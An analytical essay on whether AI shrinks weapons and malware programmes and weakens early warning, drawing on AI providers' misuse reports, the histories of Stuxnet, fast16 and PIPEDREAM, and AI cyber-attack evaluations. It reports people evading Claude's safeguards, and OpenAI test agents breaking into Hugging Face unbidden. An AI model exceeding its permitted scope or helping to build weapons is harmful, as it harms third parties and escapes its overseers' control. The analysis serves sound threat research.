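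Anthropic gives no staff numbers for the unit, before or after, and does not explain how it knows the unit's earlier size. It could see what people did with their accounts but had no obvious way to tell who else the unit employed. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, made the narrower claim in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that such agencies are "automating parts of the job". The account records support that claim better than the claim that a whole department shrank.

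In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. This case is somewhat closer to a weapons programme because a government secretly got a complex technical system without hiring a team of engineers. A provincial security unit in the Iranian city of Qom likewise used Claude to do the engineering for its surveillance tools.

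The best-documented example comes from ordinary software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner translated the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. He supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests after 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

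The headcount fell only from three to one, but the time fell much more. For small groups, Grimes's formula is close to a simple product:

$$L \approx N \times p \times t$$

The chance of a leak then depends on how many person-years people spend knowing the secret. If one engineer knows it for 11 days (about 0.03 person-years) instead of three engineers knowing it for a year (three person-years), the risk would fall about a hundredfold. This assumes the secret stops mattering when the work is finished. If the engineer could still reveal it ten years later, most of the benefit from speed would be gone.

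The estimate of three engineers for a year is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The programmer Willison (2026) checked his copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and found signs that it contained the new version of Bun. That supports Sumner's statement that the software is in use, but does not show how long people would have needed to write it.

Neither the Chinese unit nor Bun shows that a weapons programme could shrink in the same way. The Chinese unit produces reports, which don't have to be tested the way a weapon does. Sumner started with a complete working program and a set of tests that made over a million checks, so Claude could check at once whether its new code behaved like the old. The designers of a new weapon have no finished version to copy, and many of their tests are physical.

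Most people in a large weapons programme don't do design work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 people know about a programme and 300 of them are designers. If AI replaces nine out of ten designers, that still leaves 2,730 people who could talk, including technicians, guards and plant managers. The ten-year chance of a leak at Grimes's lowest *p* falls only from 11.5 to 10.5 per cent.

A government can try to keep workers in a weapons programme from learning what they are making, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. AI could make this easier if it replaced the scientists who need to see more than one part of the project. But in a very small team, each person is likely to know nearly everything, so one defector could reveal the whole project.

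### Scientists who disappear from the journals

Outsiders can also learn about a programme from where scientists work and what they publish. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had helped to make about uranium. He found none and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

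Flerov was right, more than three years before the first nuclear test. American physicists had agreed to withhold their papers. It is hard to know how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already reported on British research into a bomb. But the missing papers were a real indicator, and anyone with access to a good library could have noticed their absence.

The silence was noticeable because so many well-known people in one busy field stopped publishing at about the same time. A small team would not have this effect. For example, in a field with 2,000 active researchers, about 200 might stop publishing in a normal year because they retire, change subjects or join companies, and that number would vary by a dozen or so by chance. If a secret project recruited 300 of these researchers, the gap would be obvious, but if it recruited ten, the total would still look normal.

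An analyst could instead watch particular people, such as the few experts in a technique that a weapon requires. This might reveal even a small team, if the team needed one of those experts and the analyst had chosen the right technique.

Published papers can mislead too. In 1970 an American army journal printed an article about weapons that would affect only some ethnic groups. Zilinskas believes the article reached the general in charge of Soviet biological weapons. Soviet officers were likely to take it as a sign of official approval, because a similar Soviet article almost always would have been. But the United States had just decided to end its offensive programme.

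The movement of scientists between countries is a slower indicator. Strider Technologies, a private American intelligence company, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Some later did research related to hypersonic missiles and to warheads that penetrate deep underground. Much of this could be traced because scientists list their employers on papers and public profiles.

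Such records are useful for judging which skills a country is acquiring over decades, but they are poor evidence about any one person, since Los Alamos also does a lot of civilian science and many people go home for ordinary reasons. They also don't reveal a specific project unless somebody publishes about it.

A small automated team would leave even less evidence. It could consist of people who already worked at the institute, so there might be no job advertisements or moves from abroad. If it did hire, it would probably look for software engineers, as thousands of companies do. Biopreparat, by contrast, had to staff dozens of sites with biologists and technicians. Factories would still need such staff today, but much of the research might be finished by the time a state was hiring for production.

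### Can stolen files replace defectors?

The main reason to think smaller teams won't be so hard to detect is that they leave more digital records. When people design something together, much of what they know stays in their heads or comes up only in conversation. They have to give an AI system its instructions in writing, and its software may store every step. Sumner's 11 days of work left 6,778 saved changes to the code, which anyone with access can read in order. A comparable history of a weapon's design would be more detailed than anything Pasechnik could have remembered.

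Intelligence services steal files of this kind. Anthropic describes a hacking group, which it links to the Russian state, that used Claude in an operation that stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. In several days of analysis, the hackers worked out the system's design, parts and suppliers, along with some details of a product the company had not announced. The group also used AI to sort through hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, a task that would once have required many analysts.

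Digital records can also make a single insider far more damaging. Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed PRISM, copied a large number of secret documents. System administrators who have no part in a project's research may still be able to open its files. Thirty people might therefore be able to reveal the work of a ten-person weapons team, and Grimes's *N* should include all of them.

Sometimes an outside company holds the records. The Chinese religious-affairs unit sent its work to an American company. This may have let the unit cut its staff, but the company then described the work publicly. A full department of analysts might have been more likely to keep it secret.

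But a government can avoid this exposure by running AI on its own computers. The Malian surveillance system uses models installed locally, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the man who built it. Klein told Axios that some users had switched to open-source models, which anyone can download and run, when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. A weapons laboratory could also keep its computers off outside networks, as the designers of Aires Tide did. A foreign service would then probably need an insider to get the files out, and a small team has fewer people to recruit.

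When a state is careful, digital records make up for only part of the warning lost when fewer people know about a weapons programme. Pasechnik came forward on his own and told Britain about institutes it had thought were part of the drug industry. A hacker has to choose a target first, and has little reason to choose ten people with a computer in an ordinary research institute.

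## Malicious software found before and after its use

Hackers usually break into computers to steal something, but some write software to damage machinery or ruin research. Stuxnet, which sabotaged uranium enrichment in Iran, ran for about three years before anyone found it in 2010. Another program, fast16, falsified simulations of nuclear weapons. It dates from 2005 but became public only in 2026. PIPEDREAM, a set of tools for attacking industrial equipment, was discovered in early 2022, apparently before anyone had used it to cause damage.

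Developing a weapon like these leaves some traces, but most of them mean little to an observer who does not yet have the code.

### How investigators found them

*Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, traces Stuxnet's development. Its developers registered internet domains for the servers that would communicate with it in November 2005 and tested it in the United States in early 2006. President George W. Bush authorised the operation after seeing the results. A Dutch mole installed Stuxnet on Iranian machines in autumn 2007. It then damaged the centrifuges that enriched Iran's uranium while operators saw normal readings.

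VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, identified Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread beyond the enrichment plant at Natanz and made other computers crash. Zetter told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the United States and Israel were responsible for it.

The first public trace of fast16 was its name, which appeared in 2017 when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA). One leaked file listed programs that NSA hackers might find on a target's computer, so they could avoid interfering with other countries' operations. The entry for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

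Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found the fast16 program in 2019. *fast16* (2026), by the company's research group SentinelLABS, describes a search through malware collections from the mid-2000s for a scripting language that several later state hacking tools also used. In October 2017, somebody had uploaded a copy of the program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Even in 2026, only one of those antivirus programs flagged it, with little confidence. For years, Guerrero-Saade could not work out what fast16 did, until he and another researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, tried again with AI. They published their findings in April 2026.

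The main components of fast16 carry dates from July and August 2005. A developer can falsify such dates, but these are plausible because the central component does not run on Windows 7, released in 2009, or any later version. SentinelLABS concluded that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* repeated the claim. The gap is that long only if one counts to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Symantec's *Fast16* puts it at about two years, counting to when Stuxnet first became active. Zetter considers the two programs to be from the same period, because Stuxnet's developers were already at work in 2005. The surviving copy of fast16 is older than Stuxnet's first known use in Iran, but nobody has shown that fast16's developers started before Stuxnet's.

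Symantec also found that the program altered results in LS-DYNA, crash-simulation software descended from a Livermore weapons code, and in a similar product called AUTODYN. It interfered only with simulations that resembled the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Zetter's sources think it made sound designs look like failures so that engineers would waste time fixing them.

David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation, is confident that the target was Iran, though he cannot exclude North Korea or Syria. American intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. Albright believes that Iran later resumed it on a much smaller scale, using computer simulations and no physical tests. If he is right, a foreign government detected a weapons programme that consisted mostly of simulations and learned which software its engineers used. That government probably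 had a source inside the programme or access to its computers, either of which would have revealed far more than chip purchases or electricity use could.

PIPEDREAM became public on 13 April 2022, when DOE, CISA, NSA and FBI's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices* (2022) warned companies that run industrial equipment about the tools. The four American agencies thanked five companies but did not explain how anyone had found the tools. One of the five, Dragos, specialises in protecting industrial systems. Its chief executive, Robert Lee, said it had identified PIPEDREAM in early 2022 through its normal research and with partners, and Claims Journal (2022) noted that he would give no more specifics. S&P Global (2022) reported that an undisclosed partner had passed information to Dragos.

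What first led investigators to PIPEDREAM is still secret. It might have been an intercepted message, a spy's report or a file on a customer's computer. Without knowing which it was, outsiders cannot judge whether investigators could repeat the success.

Dragos was highly confident that a state had sponsored PIPEDREAM and that nobody had yet used it for disruption or destruction. Its developers could still have already placed it on somebody's network. ASIS International reported in February 2023 that Dragos thought the targets were electricity and gas companies in the United States and Europe, and that the developers were still working on the tools. Dragos profits from fear of such attacks, but the four agencies took the threat seriously enough to issue their own warning.

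| Program | Built | First used | Found | Trace that led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Under way by November 2005 | Autumn 2007 | 2010, by VirusBlokAda | Crashing computers outside the target |
| fast16 | Main components dated July–August 2005 | Unknown | 2019, by SentinelOne; explained in 2026 | A name in a leaked NSA file; a search of old malware |
| PIPEDREAM | Unknown | No known use by February 2023 | Early 2022, by Dragos and partners | Undisclosed |

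A software-only weapon is fielded almost as soon as it is finished, since its developers can hand it over at once. By that standard PIPEDREAM may have given no usable warning at all, because its developers might already have been able to use it when Dragos found it. A power company is more interested in how long it has before the first attack:

$$\text{time to prepare} = \text{date of first use} - \text{date of recognition}$$

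PIPEDREAM was found at least ten months before any use. Stuxnet was found almost three years after its first use, and fast16 about twenty years after, if somebody used it soon after August 2005. These intervals don't depend on when the first trace appeared. Stuxnet's developers registered their domains nearly two years before the attack, but this gave Iran no time to prepare because nobody there knew what the domains were for.

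### Weapons without a factory

Anyone can copy a malicious program in seconds, without the factory needed to turn one missile design into a hundred missiles. Production therefore involves no material purchases, waste or shipments to detect, and the whole stockpile can fit on a memory stick.

Developers still need something to test the program on. PIPEDREAM's developers had to know how its target devices behaved, including controllers made by Schneider Electric and Omron, but these are ordinary commercial products. The developers of fast16 needed copies of engineering software that car makers also buy. Either program could be tested in one room with the right equipment, and satellite images would not show the testing.

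Malicious software requires skilled people mainly during its development. The four agencies warned that PIPEDREAM would let less skilled attackers do what had previously required experts. A small team can therefore write a weapon for many users who don't know how it works, which limits how many people could reveal much about it.

Unlike a warhead, malicious code can become useless when the target's software is updated. The developers of fast16 wrote adjustments for up to ten versions of the simulation software. They added support for at least one older version after a newer one, perhaps because engineers had gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong. Symantec infers that the operation followed its targets' software updates for years. To keep such a weapon working, its owner has to keep collecting intelligence about the target, and may be caught doing so.

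A public warning can also make a software weapon less effective, while publishing a photograph of a new missile does much less to stop it working. After April 2022, any company could read which devices PIPEDREAM was meant to attack and how to protect them.

### Traces that may come before an attack

Attackers often rent servers and register domains before an attack, as Stuxnet's developers did. Some records of this are public, but legitimate companies register domains all the time. Investigators usually learn which records belong to an attacker by examining the malicious program, so the records are more useful for finding the attacker's next operation than the first one.

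Reconnaissance can be a more specific indicator, because somebody who studies one factory's control system in detail probably has a reason. But defenders see it only if it happens on their own network. An attacker who learns the same facts from an employee or a supplier, as the developers of fast16 may have done, leaves nothing on that network to detect.

An attacker may also buy a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider in. The most valuable are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about. The seller may talk, and brokers would notice if a government suddenly bought flaws in power-station equipment. AI makes such purchases a weaker indicator, because attackers can find more flaws themselves. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated search produced more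 than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though nobody has said how many were real.

Trial runs give outsiders little warning unless something goes wrong. More than a year before using Stuxnet, the attackers tested it in their own country, where Iran had little chance of hearing about it.

Copies uploaded to scanning services are the best evidence on this list, since they contain the weapon itself. A worried victim may upload one, or a developer may do so to check whether antivirus programs recognise it. A copy of fast16 was uploaded far too late to help its probable targets, and Zetter suggests that somebody from the Shadow Brokers may have uploaded it. It was then available for two years before Guerrero-Saade noticed it.

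AI providers can now see some programs while people are still writing them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools for an attack, nearly always malware. Only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. Most of this activity was far less serious than Stuxnet, but it shows that a provider often has evidence from before an attack.

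Whether the provider acts on that evidence depends partly on how it calculates risk. Cyber risk formulas usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so an account that has produced working malware but has no known victim scores zero. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic instead add the components of their score, so such an account still stands out.

By the researchers' measure, the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The 832 accounts are also not a random sample, because the researchers chose accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail.

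### How much AI speeds up the work

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how far AI models can carry out a cyberattack without human help. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The institute gave them two simulated targets, a company network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven.

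The models did better when they could use more compute during the attempt. The relationship was roughly logarithmic:

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

*C* is the compute, *a* is a constant, and *b* is the improvement from each tenfold increase. If *b* were three steps, for example, a model that completed 9 steps would complete 12 with ten times the compute and 15 with a hundred times. The institute found no level at which extra compute stopped helping, so within the range it tested, an attacker with more money could get further without waiting for a better model.

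Newer models also improve quickly. The institute estimates the longest cyber task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. According to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*, an article on the news site Yellow, the institute had put the doubling time of this length at eight months in November 2025 and at about five months in early 2026. The difference is larger than it sounds:

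$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8 \qquad\qquad 2^{12/5} \approx 5.3$$

Over a year, the tasks become almost three times as long at the slower rate and more than five times as long at the faster rate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack.

OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High for cyber risk, one level below Critical, the highest on its scale. In its tests, the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, could find flaws but could not complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found similar limits. Sol solved 7 of 11 long scenarios but only 19 of 197 problems in another set. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical.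 This rating is the company's own judgement of what the model could do, and is not evidence that anybody is building a weapon.

These tests are also only indirect evidence about how fast someone could develop another fast16. Breaking into a network takes different skills from altering a nuclear simulation so subtly that physicists believe the result. Vikram Thakur of Symantec said fast16 required massive expertise, and a model that knows both software and physics could supply some of it. But a model cannot learn from published sources which version of a program engineers in a closed facility are running. Stuxnet's operators also needed a person to get it into the plant. AI shortens the programming, but nobody has published how much of the two years before Stuxnet's installation was spent on programming.

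### How long recognition takes

Many antivirus tools look for fixed patterns taken from malware that has already been analysed. Security companies call these patterns signatures, a narrower use of the word than an arms inspector's. Each new pattern used to delay attackers, because they had to rewrite their tools before they could safely use them again. Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI could remove much of that delay, so that fixed patterns alone would no longer slow attackers down as they did.

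Defenders can instead watch how programs behave. The four agencies recommended this for industrial networks in 2022, along with checks for hostile activity inside the network. A program's behaviour is harder to disguise than its code. But defenders can observe it only once the program is running on somebody's machine, so the warning comes at the start of an attack rather than during development.

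AI also helps people who analyse malicious code. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a reprint of a July 2026 SentinelLABS study, reports that Kamluk's analysis of fast16 originally took an expert three weeks, and that a less experienced analyst assisted by AI models could do it in 8 to 10 hours. That is 12 to 15 times faster, assuming a 40-hour week.

Early models did badly when they worked alone, mistaking fast16 for an ordinary program that hides an intruder's presence, as most human analysts had at first. Guerrero-Saade and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro then turned the investigation into an eight-stage test, which SentinelLABS published under the title *Sol Searching*. GPT-5.6 Sol finished it in all three attempts, with people checking its work. In one attempt it suggested that fast16 might be a harmless tool for making software compatible, but corrected itself after looking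 more closely at what fast16's changes did. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of six model families had completed the test, both with real errors.

Faster analysis would have shortened the years between 2019 and 2026, when Guerrero-Saade had the program but couldn't explain it. It would not have helped in the two years before that, when nobody knew that the file deserved attention. At nine hours per file, analyzing an archive of 100,000 unexplained files would take 900,000 hours, and people would have to check the results. So somebody still has to choose which files to examine, and Guerrero-Saade had a leaked name and an unusual scripting language to guide him.

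Recognition took much less time in an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was using in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

| Event | Days after the attack began | Days after it ended |
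|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI recognises its own agents | 9 | 7 |

Hugging Face may have noticed the attack before disclosing it, so five days is an upper limit on how long detection took. That is much faster than the three years for Stuxnet, although the comparison makes today's defenders look slightly better than they are, because Stuxnet's developers designed it to stay hidden. Both dates still fall after the attack had ended, and a warning on the fifth day is too late to help stop an attack that lasts three days.

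OpenAI took longer to recognise its own part in the break-in than Hugging Face took to announce it, even though OpenAI had the agents' records. Someone at a company that runs thousands of agents has to connect the right records with an event elsewhere, as does someone searching an archive full of unexplained files. Nobody appears to have ordered the attack, so there was no human decision for intent-based warning to detect.

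### Software for drones that already exist

Software that lets existing drones find targets or fly as a group can also create a new weapon without new hardware. It is not strictly a software-only weapon, because it needs drones to work. Stuxnet also needed hardware, but that hardware belonged to the victim. The owner of a drone fleet must first buy or build it, and foreign observers may be able to count the aircraft.

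Once the drones are in service, however, most of the remaining lead time comes from the software. A government could install new targeting code on a thousand drones without ordering any parts. For warning purposes, it therefore makes sense to classify such code with Stuxnet if its users already have the drones, and with other aircraft programmes if they don't.

Testing is the main difference, because developers can try out much of the software in simulation but would probably want to fly it before relying on it. An observer might then see several drones manoeuvring together over a range. A flight would reveal less if the new software only changed how a drone chooses its target, because the aircraft would look the same from a distance.

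## Weapons projects found in Anthropic's account records

Satellite images can't reveal that developers are writing targeting software for a drone, but if the developers use a commercial AI model, the company that runs it may be able to read their requests. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published an account of six groups that had used its Claude models to develop conventional weapons or to support such work. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

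Governments, United Nations panels and private investigators used to reconstruct weapons projects from recovered hardware and public sources. Account records can show much earlier, and in the developers' own words, what a group is trying to build. But they cover only work done with one company's models, and outsiders can't check them.

### A missile cell in northern Yemen

The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Anthropic did not name any organisation behind the group.

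The group used Claude instead of human engineers to write guidance software, which steers a missile and keeps it stable in flight. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the first one's code. They also used Claude to simulate flights.

This probably limited how many people knew about the missiles. But the group's members had to describe their work to a model on an American company's computers, which is how Anthropic learned about it.

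They then fired a guided rocket in a field test. The test appears to have failed, because within hours they asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. A foreign radar or satellite might have detected the launch, but an observer who didn't know where the rocket was supposed to land could easily have counted it as a success.

Anthropic reported no test of the ballistic missile or the glide vehicle. Its records mostly concern software, not the engines, propellant and body that a long-range missile also needs. Anthropic acknowledged it could see only a limited part of the programme. It has no evidence that the group fielded any working weapon.

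Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through. Other companies' safeguards can fail too. MeriTalk (2026) reported in November that GAO investigators had bypassed safeguards on four widely used AI platforms, though the investigators ran too few trials to compare the companies.

Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to partners in the public and private sectors. It wrote that in each of the weapons development cases it had banned every account it could link to the group, "which shut down the whole operation". That claim is too strong for the Yemen case, because the group had already built simulation tools that work offline, without Claude, and could go on simulating flights after the ban.

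The ban also meant that Anthropic could no longer observe the project. Leaving the accounts open to continue reading them, as an intelligence agency might have wanted, would have meant that Claude kept helping to build a missile.

Anthropic did not say when the group first used Claude, when it fired the rocket or when the ban came. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much warning the records gave.

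### Five projects in China and Russia

In the Russian drone case, a small team of freelancers was writing software for a swarm of explosive drones that could pick their own targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team trained the drones' image recognition on footage of fighting in Ukraine and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region as the target in demonstrations. The team had tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reported no flights.

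The team began this work in mid-May 2026. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company stopped by the end of August, so the company must have banned the team within about three and a half months. The team's nine accounts were older than the project, and eight of them handled only ordinary freelance work. Anyone examining the accounts before May would probably have found nothing related to drone swarms.

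The freelancers claimed funding from several Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify this, and judged that the freelancers were not part of the state themselves.

One of the Chinese users, apparently a defence researcher, built software for planning attacks on an enemy's air defences. It ranked radars, missile batteries and command posts by value and vulnerability, and worked out which to jam or attack first. The user made 12 versions of it. Partway through, the default scenario changed to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases.

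No satellite image could have revealed that change, which is close to the evidence that intent-based warning requires. But armed forces plan for many wars they have not decided to fight, so one researcher's choice of scenario is much weaker evidence of intent than a commander's order.

Another Chinese user was at a much earlier stage, writing documents for a system to intercept torpedoes. One specified the software that would aim and time the system's response. The user hoped a Chinese manufacturer would approve it, with certification and operational testing to follow. Anthropic judged that a separate proposal of more than 200 pages was meant for China's navy. The user also had Claude compare the system with American ones. The user repeatedly told Claude to criticise the proposal as a hostile expert would, then revised it. A foreign navy that read those exchanges would learn which parts of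 the design were hardest to defend, though the system might never be built.

In Moscow, a procurement manager at a design bureau used Claude to look for German-made magnetometers, solar cells for spacecraft and oxygen systems for aircrew, all through suppliers in China. Draft letters to suppliers described the buyer as an unnamed research organisation. Briefings for the manager's director openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

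United Nations inspectors had to infer the purpose of Iraq's growth media from the quantities, the packaging and Iraq's false explanations. In the Moscow case, one account contained both the cover story for the seller and the real explanation for the boss, but Anthropic still could not confirm that every order was for the Russian government or its defence industry. It also noted that each request looked ordinary on its own, so a search for individually suspicious requests would probably have missed the operation.

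The remaining Chinese user edited intelligence publications and led a team of three. The team collected public information about foreign microwave weapons, including one made public only days earlier, and tried to identify the supplier of a key component. It wanted to help China copy the weapon, counter it and compare it with Chinese systems. This shows what someone in the Chinese system was interested in, but not whether China had decided to build anything.

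### What a provider can read

The table compares how far each project had got, according to Anthropic, with what a satellite might have photographed at that stage.

| Project | Furthest stage in the records | What a satellite might have photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Yemeni guided rocket | Field test | A launch, with luck |
| Russian drone swarm | Simulation; code on circuit boards | Nothing |
| Chinese air-defence targeting | Twelfth version of the software | Nothing |
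| Chinese anti-torpedo system | Proposal; parts of the software | Nothing |
| Russian procurement | Orders, at least one described as shipped | Ordinary cargo |
| Chinese study of microwave weapons | Briefings for senior leaders | Nothing |

Account records are also more specific than a chip's power trace, because the provider can often tell from a request what the user is designing. The purpose was usually clearer in these six cases than in the five biology cases in the same report, because software that detonates a drone has few civilian uses.

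Anthropic says it found most of the cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. Automatic filters flag or block dangerous requests, and investigators can combine flagged material with account information. They can then look for other accounts belonging to the same people. Anthropic has since added filters aimed at weapons development and powerful explosives.

Investigators identify users largely from what the users write, some of which is false. The user who wrote the anti-torpedo proposal claimed to work for an American defence manufacturer. Anthropic concluded that this user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to supply China's navy, but it could not identify the manufacturer. For the air-defence software, account data and flagged content pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

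When a group also uses other companies' services, Anthropic tells those companies so they can act too. It also shares information with governments "as appropriate", but does not say which governments received what. The public record does not show whether anyone who received a warning acted on it.

### What internal reports reveal about an organisation

OpenAI has published similar evidence about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. As in the weapons projects, the operators gave internal documents to an AI model to edit. They also posted publicly, so investigators could compare what they wrote in private with what they did.

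OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The progress report mentioned a hashtag the campaign had launched. OpenAI's investigators found it on several websites from late October, alongside cartoons that matched the campaign's themes. The hashtag is good corroboration because the phrase was rare and unidiomatic in Japanese. Another document described a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal details. OpenAI had already found a site with that name in 2024 and linked it to a Chinese influence operation.

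The user's documents also described the organisation behind the campaign. According to one, a single province had 300 operators, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service might otherwise need a defector to learn this, as Western governments did with Biopreparat. But investigators can't confirm a staff list from public posts, and OpenAI said it could neither prove nor disprove all of the user's claims.

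Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, calling the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". They were not necessarily effective. According to one of the user's own updates, the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments:

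$$\frac{150}{50{,}000} = 0.3\%$$

This figure is more believable than a boast, because I would not expect an official to invent such a poor result. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called OpenAI's allegations completely groundless, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026).

Plans are less reliable evidence of actual work than progress reports. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election-interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious of this user's projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no real-world activity that matched the proposals. The Chinese anti-torpedo proposal may also have led to nothing.

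On 8 October 2026 OpenAI exposed a supposed Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. Its local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently unaware that they were working for a Russian operation. Internal documents covered their pay, hiring and firing. OpenAI concluded from this that the Russians probably controlled the think tank and did not merely work for it, according to *OpenAI*, an article in the Bulgarian news outlet 24 Chasa.

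The operation had some effect. During protests in Bolivia, it spread a fake recording about plans to cut off water to La Paz, and the government issued a denial. But the operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had played no part, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. An Iranian group in the same OpenAI report used a misleading calculation to measure its success on social media.

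Weapons developers, like other people who write internal reports, have reason to exaggerate to impress a superior or a client, so analysts should be wary of a progress report that claims a missile is nearly ready. The questions the Yemeni group asked Claude after its field test are better evidence, since its members had nothing to gain by saying that a successful rocket had failed.

### How far to trust the providers

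Anthropic writes that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Three Chinese cases and one Yemeni case therefore don't mean that China has three times as many such projects as Yemen. Nor do six cases reveal how many there are in all. If *h* is the share of weapons projects that use Claude, *d* is the share of those that Anthropic detects, and *p* is the share of detected cases that it publishes, the total number *N* is roughly:

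$$N \approx \frac{6}{h \times d \times p}$$

If half of all projects used Claude, Anthropic detected half of those, and it published half of what it detected, there would be about 48 projects. If a tenth used Claude and Anthropic detected a fifth of those, but still published half, there would be about 600. These shares are invented. Anthropic knows *p*, the share of detected projects it published, but it can't know how many projects it missed or how many never used its models.

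Independent researchers have checked parts of other cases. In July, Microsoft reported on a hacking method that Anthropic later found a Russian espionage group using. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community in Israel. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, and that none of them had heard of it. This confirmed that the institute was deceptive, but not that Russians were behind it.

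The weapons cases are harder to check because most of the work never appeared in public. Readers have to trust Anthropic about what the users wrote and where they were located.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to publish some cases and not others. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that the same report accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese AI companies of copying Claude. These companies compete with Anthropic, and examples of Chinese military use support its policy of not offering Claude in China. But admitting that Claude helped people build a missile is embarrassing for Anthropic, so I doubt that it invented the Yemeni case. Its interests are more likely to affect which cases it chooses and how important it makes them sound.

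OpenAI's interests are more obvious in its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The report describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American data centres, tariffs and technology policy. One probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. OpenAI could not establish who employed the other.

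OpenAI, which needs data centres, found almost no sign that real people had engaged with the posts. It still called the targeting of data centres significant because it showed what Chinese operators were trying out. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) said in a headline that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". OpenAI acknowledged that many Americans sincerely worry about electricity prices, but a company that publicises a few foreign posts that side with its critics can still make ordinary opposition look suspicious. OpenAI has also used its findings in policy messages. For example, it promoted the February report in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, an issue of its global affairs newsletter.

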